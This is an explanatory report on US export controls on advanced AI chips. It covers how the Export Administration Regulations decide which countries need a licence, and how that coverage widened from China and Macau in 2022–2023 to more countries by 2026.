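# Which countries US export controls on advanced AI chips cover, and how that changed from 2022 to 2026

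## How US export rules decide which countries are covered

The United States restricts foreign sales of advanced AI chips, the data-centre processors used to train and run AI systems. The restrictions are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on commercial goods and technology that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Its first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, required a licence for sales to China. BIS extended the requirement to Macau in January 2023 and to about forty more countries that October. In January 2025 it published a worldwide licence requirement, which it never enforced. In November 2026 it added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries covered.

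There is no single list of covered countries behind these dates. Whether a particular shipment needs a licence depends on five questions:

1. What is the item?
2. Where is it going?
3. Who will receive it?
4. What will the recipient use it for?
5. If the answers so far call for a licence, does an exception lift the requirement?

A country is covered in the ordinary sense when the destination alone is enough to require a licence. Germany is not covered in that sense, but a buyer there can still need a licence if its parent company is Chinese.

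The legal authority for these rules comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. As BIS notes in its *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* (2026), the Act exempts them from the usual US requirements to publish a proposal, take comments and delay the effective date. BIS has used this exemption to issue several of the chip rules as "interim final rules", which bind exporters while the agency is still collecting comments. This is part of why the countries covered have changed so often.

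### What counts as an export

BIS has power only over items that are "subject to the EAR". BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* puts these in the category:

- everything physically in the United States, including goods passing through;
- goods of US origin, wherever in the world they are;
- foreign-made goods with more than a set share of controlled US content (25 per cent by value for most destinations, 10 per cent for Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, and no minimum at all for some items);
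- certain foreign-made goods that are the direct product of US technology or software.

The direct-product route matters a great deal for AI chips because Nvidia, the American company that designs the best-known ones, has them made abroad, chiefly in Taiwan. If a chip is subject to the EAR, the exporter has to check whether it needs a licence. BIS warns readers not to confuse being subject to the EAR with needing a licence.

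Three kinds of movement can require a licence, so the rules can still apply to a chip after its first foreign sale. An export is a shipment out of the United States. A shipment that passes through other countries on the way counts as an export to its final destination, according to the text of the regulation on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces customs rules. A reexport, under BIS's *Reexport* definition, is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use inside a single foreign country. For example, sending a server from California to Malaysia is an export, sending it on from Malaysia to China is a reexport, and selling it from one firm in Kuala Lumpur to another is an in-country transfer.

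The EAR also treats the release of technology or source code to a foreign national as a "deemed" export, even when nothing crosses a border. The AI-chip licence requirements do not apply to deemed exports, according to the June 2026 text of *Regional stability* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations. They do not, on their own, require a licence for a Chinese engineer who works on chip designs in California.

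### The item: control numbers and computing power

Every entry on BIS's Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit gives the category (3 for electronics, 4 for computers) and the letter gives the type of item (A for hardware, D for software, E for technology). Advanced AI chips are in ECCN 3A090, and computers that contain them in 4A090.

ECCN 3A090 is a set of performance thresholds and does not depend on a product's name. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which BIS defines in its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

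TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. The bit length is the number of bits used to store each number, and BIS adds up the result over all the processing units on the chip.

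The Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that went on sale in 2022, has a TPP of about 16,000. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, equates 12 million TPP with the peak computing power of about 750 H100s, and 12,000,000 ÷ 750 = 16,000. This corresponds to about 500 trillion multiply-accumulate steps a second on 16-bit numbers (2 × 500 × 16 = 16,000). The H100 does about twice as many steps on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP stays the same (2 × 1,000 × 8). The formula multiplies by bit length so that a manufacturer cannot lower a chip's score by quoting its speed at a different precision.

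BIS's February 2025 text divides the entry into three paragraphs. Paragraph 3A090.a covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" (TPP divided by chip area) of 5.92 or more. The density test catches small chips that a buyer could combine to do the work of a large one. Paragraph 3A090.b covers some weaker data-centre chips below those thresholds, and 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used alongside AI chips. A chip with a TPP under 4,800 that was not designed or marketed for data centres, such as an ordinary gaming card, falls outside both 3A090.a and 3A090.b.

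The November 2026 rule also applies TPP to data centres, requiring a licence when the combined TPP that a data centre makes available to certain customers exceeds 12 million.

### The destination: country groups

The EAR sorts countries into groups, in a table that BIS publishes as its *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. The D columns record a reason for concern and the A columns record some form of trust, mostly membership of the international export-control clubs. Five columns matter for AI chips:

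- **D:1**, national security. China, Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Cambodia are members.
- **D:4**, missile technology. It includes China, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Israel.
- **D:5**, countries under a US arms embargo.
- **A:5**, the closest partners, among them Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea.
- **A:6**, a second circle of partners that includes Israel, Singapore and Taiwan.

BIS's table of 26 August 2026 lists 22 countries in D:5: Afghanistan, Belarus, Burma, the Central African Republic, China, Cuba, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Haiti, Iran, Iraq, Lebanon, Libya, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Syria, Venezuela and Zimbabwe.

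A country can belong to more than one group. The licence requirement that BIS introduced in October 2023 applies to destinations in D:1, D:4 or D:5 unless they are also in A:5 or A:6. Israel, for example, is in D:4 but is exempt because it is also in A:6. Other A groups do not give this exemption. Exports to Kazakhstan still need a licence because it is in D:1, even though it is also in A:4, the column for members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

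| Destination | D:1, D:4 or D:5? | A:5 or A:6? | Does the country-group test require a licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | none | A:5 | no |
| Israel | D:4 | A:6 | no |
| Vietnam | D:1 | none | yes |
| Saudi Arabia | D:4 | none | yes |
| Cambodia | D:1 | none | yes |
| Macau | D:1 and D:4 | none | yes |
| China | D:1, D:4 and D:5 | none | yes |

BIS can also name a country directly and bypass the table. The United Arab Emirates was in D:4 until July 2026, when BIS (2026) moved it to A:5, with Germany and Japan. The country-group test alone would then have ended its licence requirement, but Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that BIS still requires a licence for AI chips going to the Emirates unless it has approved the recipients. The November 2026 rule also lists its five countries by name, though none of them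 is in any D group and Singapore is in A:6. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the same rule formally withdrew the worldwide requirement of January 2025 and returned the strongest chips to the country-group test.

The State Department determines which countries are in D:5. The group reproduces its list of arms embargoes, and under a note to the BIS table, the State Department's version prevails wherever the two differ. The State Department lifted its embargo on Cambodia in a rule of 7 November 2025, citing the country's pursuit of peace and renewed defence cooperation with Washington. Cambodia legally left D:5 that day, although BIS did not update its own table until 3 February 2026. The decision was unrelated to AI chips, but Cambodian buyers of them no longer face the strict review that applies to D:5 countries. They still need a licence because Cambodia is in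 D:1.

### Hong Kong and Macau

Hong Kong no longer has its own row in the table. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2012) listed it separately, in Country Group A. In July 2020, after Beijing imposed a national security law on the city, President Trump declared in Executive Order 13936 that Hong Kong was no longer autonomous enough to justify different treatment from the rest of China. BIS removed it as a separate destination that December. Under the EAR, a chip sent to Hong Kong now counts as sent to China, which is in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.

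Macau, the other Chinese territory with its own customs and administration, kept its row. It is in D:1 and D:4 but not D:5, because the State Department's embargo list names China and has no separate entry for Macau. The omission matters because the chip rules use D:5 to identify companies by the location of their headquarters as well as to control shipments, and a test that mentioned only D:5 would miss a firm based in Macau. The regulations therefore repeatedly use the phrase "Macau or a destination specified in Country Group D:5". A summary of these rules that mentions only "D:5" may have left out Macau by accident.

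### The recipient, the use and the exceptions

An export can need a licence because of who receives it, even if the destination country alone would not require one. Exporters need a licence to send specified goods to companies and institutions on BIS's Entity List, wherever they are. Under the headquarters test, AI chips also need a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. The test therefore covers a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Frankfurt.

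The intended use can also trigger a requirement. The data-centre rule of November 2026 applies when an exporter knows that the chips will go to a facility renting large amounts of computing power to companies from Macau or D:5 countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that exporters may not deliberately remain ignorant. If the data centre will not provide enough information about its customers, BIS treats the refusal as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before going ahead.

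A licence exception allows a shipment that would otherwise need a licence, provided that the exporter meets its conditions. Two exceptions, NAC and ACA, cover some chips in the 3A090 entry, including powerful ones that are not meant for data centres. Another, Strategic Trade Authorization, is generally open to the A:5 partners for many sensitive goods, though in the Emirates BIS limits it to approved entities. The November 2026 rule abolished two exceptions that the worldwide scheme of 2025 had introduced for AI chips.

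### What happens to an application

A licence requirement means that an exporter must ask for permission, and other departments help BIS decide whether to grant it. According to BIS, the Defense Department reviews applications for items controlled for national security or regional stability. Regional stability is the main ground for the AI-chip controls. The Energy and State Departments take part when the item or destination concerns them.

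BIS handles the request under a licence review policy set by the regulations. Under a presumption of approval, the applicant can expect a licence unless something about the deal raises concern. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh the chip, buyer and use without a presumption either way. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant can expect a refusal unless they show why this sale should be different. BIS can attach conditions to any licence it grants.

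Licence review policy can vary within one country. For items on the national security list, an older copy of the BIS rules set a general policy of approving sales to civilian users in China and a presumption of denial where the goods would make a material contribution to its military. For AI chips, the policy has depended on the chip itself. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. China remained covered because the chips still required a licence, but sales that BIS would normally have refused became possible.

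Under the November 2026 rule, as A&O Shearman describes it, the policies line up with the country groups as follows:

| Transaction | Review policy |
|---|---|
| Certain lower-performance chips for China or Macau, or for companies with headquarters there | case by case |
| Everything else involving Macau or a D:5 country | presumption of denial |
| D:1 and D:4 destinations, and the United Arab Emirates | presumption of approval |

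Exporting an H100 to either Vietnam or China requires a licence, but BIS presumes it will approve sales to a Vietnamese buyer with no Chinese parent company. For Vietnam and Saudi Arabia, the requirement mainly lets the US government see who is buying and set terms.

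## Why the first controls covered China, and then Macau

The US government first restricted AI chip sales to China by letter. On 26 August 2022 it told Nvidia that the company immediately needed a licence to export its A100 data-centre chip or the forthcoming H100 to China (including Hong Kong) or Russia. Nvidia disclosed the order in a filing to the US stock-market regulator, according to WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China*. The requirement also covered servers containing these chips. According to Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*, it extended to any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips.

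AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, received a similar order for its top AI chip, the MI250. McGregor (2022) reported in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales* that AMD could still sell the less powerful MI100 in China and expected no material loss. Nvidia, by contrast, warned that it could lose up to $400 million in sales.

BIS used an "is informed" letter, a notice to a particular company that certain exports need a licence. It rarely does this, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Global Trade & National Security's Trade Matters Newsletter* (2022). The law firm traces the power to the military end-use rule, which lets BIS act against an unacceptable risk that goods will reach military users in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia or Venezuela. That explains why the letter covered Russia. Russia's inclusion cost Nvidia nothing, since the company said it had no customers there.

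Such letters bind only the companies that receive them, so another chip designer could have sold an equivalent product to the same Chinese buyer. Six weeks later BIS issued a rule that applied to everyone.

### What the rule of 7 October 2022 controlled

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) had four main parts, which took effect on three different dates that month.

| Part | What needed a licence | In force from |
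|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Chips in ECCN 3A090 and computers in 4A090 going to China | 21 October |
| Supercomputers | Many chips and computers, including much weaker ones, for use in a supercomputer in China | 21 October |
| Chipmaking | Specified chipmaking equipment going to China, and any item subject to the EAR for use in an advanced chip factory there | 7 October |
| Help by US persons | Supplying or servicing goods for such a factory, even goods outside the EAR | 12 October |

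BIS created the two ECCNs for AI chips in this rule. It also wrote a foreign direct product rule to bring foreign-made chips bound for China under US control.

Under the supercomputer control, an exporter who knew that a chip would go into a supercomputer in China needed a licence, even if the chip fell well below the 3A090 thresholds. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops of double-precision computing power, or 200 of single-precision, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second.

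For chipmaking, BIS drew the line at factories producing any of three things:

- logic chips, which process data, at the 16/14-nanometre generation or more advanced, or with non-planar transistors;
- NAND flash memory with 128 layers or more;
- DRAM, the working memory in computers, with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less.

The controls on chipmaking were meant to limit China's ability to produce the chips it could no longer buy. Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022) quotes the BIS announcement, which said the agency meant to limit China's ability to "both purchase and manufacture" high-end chips with military uses. A ban on purchases alone would have given Chinese factories a larger home market to supply.

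The limits on US persons also barred American engineers and companies from servicing foreign-made machines in advanced Chinese factories without a licence, even where the machines were outside BIS's jurisdiction.

BIS set a presumption of denial for nearly all of this. The main exception was for chip factories in China whose owners had their headquarters in the US or in an A:5 or A:6 country. BIS would judge applications to supply those factories case by case. It expected about 1,700 extra licence applications a year, 1,600 of them for chips and computers.

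BIS was concerned about chips that stayed in China. Until 7 April 2023, a temporary licence let companies from outside the main countries of concern keep assembling, testing and distributing the restricted chips in China, provided the final customers were elsewhere.

### The original performance thresholds

In the 2022 version, a chip had to meet two conditions to fall within ECCN 3A090:

1. It could exchange data with other chips, apart from certain memory chips, at 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting both directions.
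2. Its processing score, which BIS calculated in essentially the same way as the later TPP, came to 4,800 or more.

The A100 just met both thresholds. It performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a score of 4,992 (624 × 8), and its links run at 600 gigabytes a second. The August letter to Nvidia had used the A100 as its benchmark, and the October rule turned that into numerical limits that applied to every manufacturer.

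The data-transfer condition had a technical rationale. Developers train large AI models on thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, so slow links leave fast processors idle. But because a chip had to meet both conditions, a designer could take it out of the entry by slowing only the links.

### Why the rule was about China

BIS gave three reasons in the preamble. It said advanced computing was helping China's armed forces make faster and more accurate decisions and build autonomous systems for radar, jamming and signals intelligence. It said the technology was also improving calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and enabling the Chinese state to monitor and track its citizens without regard for their rights.

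The most concrete evidence concerned nuclear weapons. China's National University of Defense Technology had used American processors to build the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers, which the US government believed were being used for nuclear explosive work. BIS had put the university on the Entity List in 2015. BIS also cited a 2021 US intelligence assessment that China intended to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. BIS described military uses of AI in more general terms and did not tie them to particular chips.

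These reasons could have justified a narrower rule against military buyers, and BIS already had one. BIS argued for covering the whole country because the older rule depended on exporters knowing who the military users were. Under its policy of "military-civil fusion", the Chinese government works to remove the barriers between the defence sector and civilian research and industry. BIS said this made it harder to tell which goods were for a restricted use. It made this point about help from US persons, but the same reasoning underlies the chip controls, since a rule about military use stops very few sales if exporters cannot tell a civilian data centre from one that also serves the army.

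Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader rationale. He said that the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale" and tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He argued that this was no longer enough, and that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

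The two rationales lead to different policies. If the aim is to keep chips out of weapons programmes, officials should be able to license a sale to a Chinese hospital once they are satisfied about the buyer, but that sale is a problem if the aim is to widen the technological lead, because it adds to China's total computing power. BIS justified the October rule by military use and human rights, and did so again a year later in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). But the review policy fits Sullivan's aim at least as well, since the presumption of denial for chips made no allowance for civilian buyers.

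The October rule did not target Russia, which the August letter had named alongside China. It did not need to, because the United States and its allies had already placed Russia under what Sullivan, in the same speech, called the most stringent technology restrictions ever imposed on a major economy. He said Russia was using chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He concluded that export controls could prevent particular sales and also impose costs on an adversary and wear down its capabilities over time, which bears on China too.

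The new regional-stability requirement applied only to China. BIS also placed the new entries under its anti-terrorism controls, which required licences for Iran, North Korea and Syria, but those countries already faced much wider restrictions.

### Acting before the allies

BIS described the new chip control as "unilateral". The United States normally prefers to control sensitive goods through international regimes, whose members adopt a common list. BIS said it would replace its own control with the shared version if one of these regimes later controlled the same technology.

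The Export Control Reform Act provides a procedure for controlling emerging technologies that includes public notice and comment, but BIS declined to use it for the chipmaking equipment, citing an urgent need to counter China's actions. An international agreement would have taken even longer, because the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main export control regime for goods with both civilian and military uses, decides by consensus, and Russia is a member.

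Acting alone was less risky for AI chips than for the machines that make them. Nvidia and AMD are American, and the foreign direct product rule covered chips that other companies made abroad with US technology. Dutch and Japanese manufacturers could supply much of the chipmaking equipment that American ones no longer could, and their governments did not introduce their own restrictions until 2023. Sullivan had called alliances a pillar of US technology strategy and said that much of the work abroad had been in lockstep with partners, but the US issued this rule first and sought agreement afterwards.

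### Objections from Beijing and from industry

The day after the rule came out, China's Foreign Ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls to hold back Chinese companies, and predicted that the rule would also hurt American companies. In December 2022 China opened a dispute at the World Trade Organization (WTO), calling the controls protectionist and a threat to global supply chains. The United States replied that the controls were a national security issue, which the WTO was not the right place to discuss.

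The disagreement is over who decides what counts as security. WTO rules let members restrict trade to protect their essential security interests, and Washington has long held that each member judges those interests for itself. If Washington is right, the Chinese complaint fails however much commercial harm the controls do; otherwise, a WTO panel could ask whether a ban that also covers civilian buyers is really a security measure.

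American companies mostly accepted the aim of the controls but objected to the method. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chipmakers, urged the government to keep the rules targeted and to work with other countries so that foreign competitors would not take the lost business. Nvidia had been developing the H100 partly in China, and the August letter required a licence for the technology as well as for finished chips. The company warned that it might have to move some operations out of the country. It could apply for licences to sell to Chinese customers, but had no assurance that the government would grant any.

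The government made concessions on supply chains, but none of substance on sales to Chinese customers. It let Nvidia continue its H100 development work in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*. In the October 2022 rule, BIS acknowledged that it might disrupt companies' activities and offered a temporary licence for assembly and testing as a remedy. It also let goods already on their way to China complete the journey within a month. BIS extended the deadline for public comments from 12 December 2022 to 31 January 2023, and answered them in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule that widened the chip controls that October.

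### Macau, January 2023

The October controls covered Hong Kong as part of China, as BIS confirmed in its answers to exporters' questions. They did not apply to Macau, which was still a separate destination. For nearly three months, the new chip controls did not require a licence to sell an H100 to a buyer in Macau, although sending it on to the mainland required one.

BIS closed the gap on 17 January 2023, in a rule published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, as 88 FR 2821. It gave two reasons for adding Macau to the chip controls in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls: Updates to the Controls To Add Macau* (2023):

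- Macau is a special administrative region of China. Portugal returned it to Chinese sovereignty in 1999, and Beijing is responsible for its defence and foreign relations, though it has limited autonomy in economic and commercial matters.
- Items could be diverted from Macau to the mainland.

BIS also justified the controls on chip factories and supercomputers by saying that China had invested large sums in a special economic zone to develop semiconductors in Macau.

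The rule applied all the October controls to Macau on the same terms as to China, including the foreign direct product rules, the presumption of denial and the limits on licence exceptions. But BIS said Macau would remain a separate destination under the EAR, in line with the US Macau Policy Act of 1999.

Neither reason rested on a known case of smuggling. BIS referred to a "potential risk" of diversion and said that questions it had received since October had informed the change. It did not accuse Macau's companies or government of military uses like those it attributed to China. The risk that chips might not stay in a place was therefore a new reason to control exports to it. This reason was easy to apply to Macau because of its constitutional position, but it could also apply to any country with weak customs enforcement or close trade ties to China, including countries over which Beijing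 has no authority.

### What the destination test left open

Even with Macau included, the controls restricted chips mainly by destination. This left Chinese companies with four ways to obtain advanced computing power, some legal and some not.

The October rule controlled chips by destination, so a Chinese company could buy H100s for a data centre in Singapore without a licence. The exceptions were companies on the Entity List. These included 28 Chinese organisations for which BIS tightened the rules on foreign-made goods, among them the AI companies SenseTime and iFlytek. BIS did not yet use the location of a company's headquarters to decide who could buy a chip, though it did use it elsewhere in the rule to give foreign-owned factories in China more lenient review and to control some chip designs leaving China.

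Smugglers could resell chips to China through third countries. Sending a controlled chip from Malaysia to China without a licence was illegal under the October rule, and still is. But the first sale, to Malaysia, needed no licence, so no US official had to check the buyer beforehand. Exporters had to watch for warning signs themselves, and BIS advised sellers to ask distributors who the final customer would be. Estimates of how many chips took this route vary widely.

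Chinese developers could rent advanced chips abroad without having them shipped to China. The rule controlled exports, reexports and transfers of goods, software and technology. A Chinese developer who logged in to a data centre in Japan and paid for time on its H100s received none of these in the ordinary sense. The supercomputer control did not cover such rentals, because it applied only to machines in China or on their way there.

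The fourth route was to design chips that fell outside the thresholds, which Nvidia did openly. China had accounted for as much as a quarter of its data-centre revenue, according to Fortune (2024), so Nvidia had a strong reason to find something it could still sell there. It developed two versions of its existing products for Chinese customers, the A800 and H800, which South China Morning Post's *Tech war* describes as workarounds.

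The A800 had the same processing speed as the A100, but its links ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. The H800 was a version of the H100 with slower links. Both chips exceeded the October rule's processing threshold of 4,800, the H800 by far, but neither met its data-transfer condition, so they did not need a licence as 3A090 chips.

Slower links make it less efficient to train a large model across many chips, so Fortune's statement that such chips "still offered the same advanced capabilities" is a little too strong. Slower links matter much less for work that a single chip or a small group can do, such as running a smaller, already trained model. Even for training, a developer could make up part of the loss by buying more chips or writing software that moved less data between them. The thresholds had made training somewhat more expensive in China, but Chinese companies could still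 get the processing power.

Nvidia had acted legally, because the A800 and H800 met the published performance limits. BIS concluded from the two chips that the limits were in the wrong place, and in October 2023 it removed the data-transfer condition, which brought both chips under control.

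## October 2023: the licence requirement spreads to three country groups

Before BIS rewrote its performance thresholds, the US had begun to restrict sales outside China, again starting with Nvidia. In the quarter ending 30 July 2023, US officials told the company that it needed licences to send some A100 and H100 products to "certain customers and other regions, including some countries in the Middle East". Nvidia disclosed this in a quarterly filing dated 28 August, which Fox Business' *Biden administration restricting Nvidia's sales of AI chips to some countries* quotes. Licences were already required for China and Russia, and by then for Macau too, according to eeNews Europe's *Nvidia warns of Middle East AI export restrictions*.

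Nvidia did not name the countries or give a reason. Arab News' *US curbs AI chip exports from Nvidia to some Middle East countries* reports that US officials said the 2022 letter addressed the risk that chips might reach the Chinese military, directly or by diversion. The same concern probably prompted the new letter, although the South China Morning Post reported at the time that it was unclear what risk sales to the Middle East posed.

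Nvidia said the requirement did not affect "a meaningful portion" of its revenue. Its sales outside the United States, China and Taiwan came to about $1.9 billion that quarter, or 13.9 per cent of its $13.5 billion revenue, and the Middle East accounted for only part of that.

BIS extended the wider licence requirement from Nvidia to all exporters in a rule released on 17 October 2023 and effective on 17 November. Some companies had asked for longer notice. BIS answered that a six-month delay to the 2022 rule would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

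### The formula and the number of countries

The chip control had previously named China and Macau. The October 2023 rule instead required a licence for any destination in country groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6.

BIS applied the same country scope to its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. A chip shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to a customer in Saudi Arabia therefore needs a licence, just as one shipped from California does. BIS also added the headquarters test for Chinese-owned buyers elsewhere.

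The rule added 43 countries, though some published counts are as low as about 40. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the annual compilation of US rules, reproduces the table of country groups as it stood on 1 January 2024, six weeks after the rule took effect. It lists 47 destinations in D:1, D:4 or D:5, but Israel and Cyprus are excluded because they are also in A:6, and China and Macau were already covered.

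| Group that brings the destination in | Destinations on 1 January 2024 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| D:5 (US arms embargo) | Asia: Afghanistan, Burma, Cambodia, China, Iran, Iraq, Lebanon, North Korea, Syria; Africa: Central African Republic, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Libya, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Zimbabwe; Americas: Cuba, Haiti, Venezuela; Europe: Belarus, Russia | 22 |
| D:1 (national security) but not D:5 | Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Macau, Moldova, Mongolia, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam, Yemen | 14 |
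| D:4 (missile technology) but not D:1 or D:5 | Bahrain, Egypt, Jordan, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | 9 |

The figure of 43 overstates the practical change, because Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria were already under embargoes or sanctions that went far beyond AI chips. For the other 37, a licence requirement on the most powerful data-centre chips was a much larger change.

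The exemption for partners removed only two countries from the list, although A:5 and A:6 together had more than forty members. The other members, including Germany and Japan, were already outside D:1, D:4 and D:5. Taiwan was in only one D group, D:3, which concerns chemical and biological weapons and is not used in the chip rule.

### BIS's reasons for going beyond China

BIS said it wanted to stop diversion through third countries, "particularly those with AI commercial and research ties to the PRC". It had made the same argument about Macau nine months earlier, but Macau, unlike these countries, is under Beijing's authority.

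BIS was also concerned about Chinese companies operating abroad. It cited credible public reporting that some were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries, and that some were using or running data centres outside China that contained these chips. Buying through a subsidiary abroad was largely legal at the time. BIS did not name the companies or estimate how many chips they had obtained.

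One commenter had pointed out that restricting exports by destination could not stop the rental of computing power abroad. BIS replied that it shared the concern and asked cloud companies for their views on possible rules, but it did not control rentals directly. The wider licence requirement gave officials only indirect influence over them. A company that wanted H100s for a data centre in Riyadh now had to apply for a licence, and officials could ask who its customers would be before approving the sale.

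### Why BIS used lists made for other purposes

None of the three D groups is based on the risk that a chip will end up in China. BIS said this risk justified covering the added countries, but it gave no country-by-country evidence and did not explain why it used existing groups instead of a new list.

Reusing the existing country groups was practical because exporters' compliance staff already had the table in their procedures. According to Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Difference Between the Various Country Lists in the EAR*, the groups' main purpose is to determine whether a licence exception is available, and identifying countries of concern is secondary. The old groups also let BIS restrict Saudi Arabia and Vietnam without accusing either of anything new, whereas a new list would have required it to say publicly which governments it did not trust to keep American chips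 out of China.

The government also revises the country groups from time to time. In an earlier rule, *Amendments to Country Groups for Russia and Yemen*, BIS said it was reviewing all the groups to make sure they matched current security and non-proliferation policy. Because the chip rule uses these groups to define where it applies, any revision can change which countries are covered by the AI chip licence requirement, even if the revision was made for other reasons. Besides the later changes for Cambodia and the United Arab Emirates, Nicaragua has been added to D:5 since January 2024.

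### How well the lists fit the risk

Despite the origin of the lists, the formula covered countries that an official worried about diversion might have chosen anyway. It included 11 of the 14 countries that share a land border with China, all except Bhutan, India and Nepal. It also included all six Gulf monarchies (Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates), which had close commercial ties with China and the money to build large data centres.

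Many of the others have no obvious connection to AI. Haiti, Eritrea, the Central African Republic and South Sudan were covered because they were on the arms embargo list, D:5. Moldova, Georgia and Armenia were covered because they were in D:1, which includes most of the former Soviet republics. BIS also reviewed applications for D:5 countries more strictly, which produced especially odd results. On paper, a request to send H100s to Haiti faced a presumption of denial, while one for Pakistan faced a presumption of approval, even though BIS lists Pakistan in its groups for nuclear, chemical and biological, and missile concerns. Sales to military or weapons programmes in Pakistan could still fall under other restrictions.

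Covering too many countries does limited harm, since there is little demand for H100s in Haiti or Eritrea, for example. The more serious problem is that the formula left out several of the most likely transit points in Asia.

Singapore was not in any D group, so the licence requirement would not have covered it even without its place in A:6. Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand were in neither the A nor the D groups, only in Group B, a general list that includes most of the world. A locally owned reseller in Kuala Lumpur could therefore still buy H100s as freely as before.

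Leaving out Singapore and Malaysia can be defended, but only if sellers can recognise a false buyer. Both countries are hubs of the legitimate chip trade, and their distributors, assembly plants and testing sites would have had to deal with licences for ordinary business. Unlicensed onward shipment to China remained illegal, and the new headquarters test covered buyers in either country that had Chinese parent companies. However, a smuggler could get past that test by setting up a locally owned company and concealing where the chips were going next. BIS had widened the controls because it doubted that sellers could always find out where chips would end up, yet it kept relying on sellers in Singapore and Malaysia until it added both countries in November 2026.

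### How BIS decides applications from the added countries

BIS set a presumption of denial for Macau and D:5 countries. It set a presumption of approval for the remaining D:1 and D:4 destinations, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS expected the changes to its licence requirements to produce about 200 more applications a year, but left its overall estimate unchanged because it had received fewer applications in the first year of the 2022 controls than the 1,700 it had predicted. A presumption of approval does not guarantee a licence by a particular date, which matters to a customer planning a data centre around thousands of chips.

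The wider licence requirement could also have disrupted factories that assemble or test chips in the added countries for customers elsewhere. BIS issued a temporary general licence, valid until the end of 2025, that let companies continue such work in the covered countries. Companies could use it if their headquarters and ultimate parent were outside Macau and D:5, and if the finished chips were for use outside the covered countries by customers who met the same headquarters and ownership condition.

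Nvidia reported no meaningful effect on its sales in the quarter before the rule took hold. In November 2023 it said that China and the other affected destinations had provided about a quarter of its data-centre revenue and that it expected sales there to fall significantly, according to Fortune (2023), but it expected growth in other regions to more than make up for the loss. China alone had accounted for as much as a quarter of that revenue, so the newly covered countries probably contributed little.

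### Exceptions for weaker and consumer chips

The 2023 rule brought more chips under control as well as more countries. BIS did not want to handle every one of these chips through a full licence application, so it created a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). This covers two kinds of chip:

- data-centre chips in 3A090.b, which at the time meant those with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a performance density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92;
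- chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more that their makers neither design nor market for data centres, such as the most powerful gaming cards.

Nvidia's H100 and A800 do not qualify, because both are data-centre chips in 3A090.a.

| Type of chip | Macau and D:5 countries | Other covered destinations |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre chip in 3A090.a | licence, presumption of denial | licence, presumption of approval |
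| Data-centre chip in 3A090.b | notice to BIS under the exception | no licence or notice |
| Other chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more | notice to BIS under the exception | no licence or notice |
| Other chip with a TPP below 4,800 | outside 3A090 | outside 3A090 |

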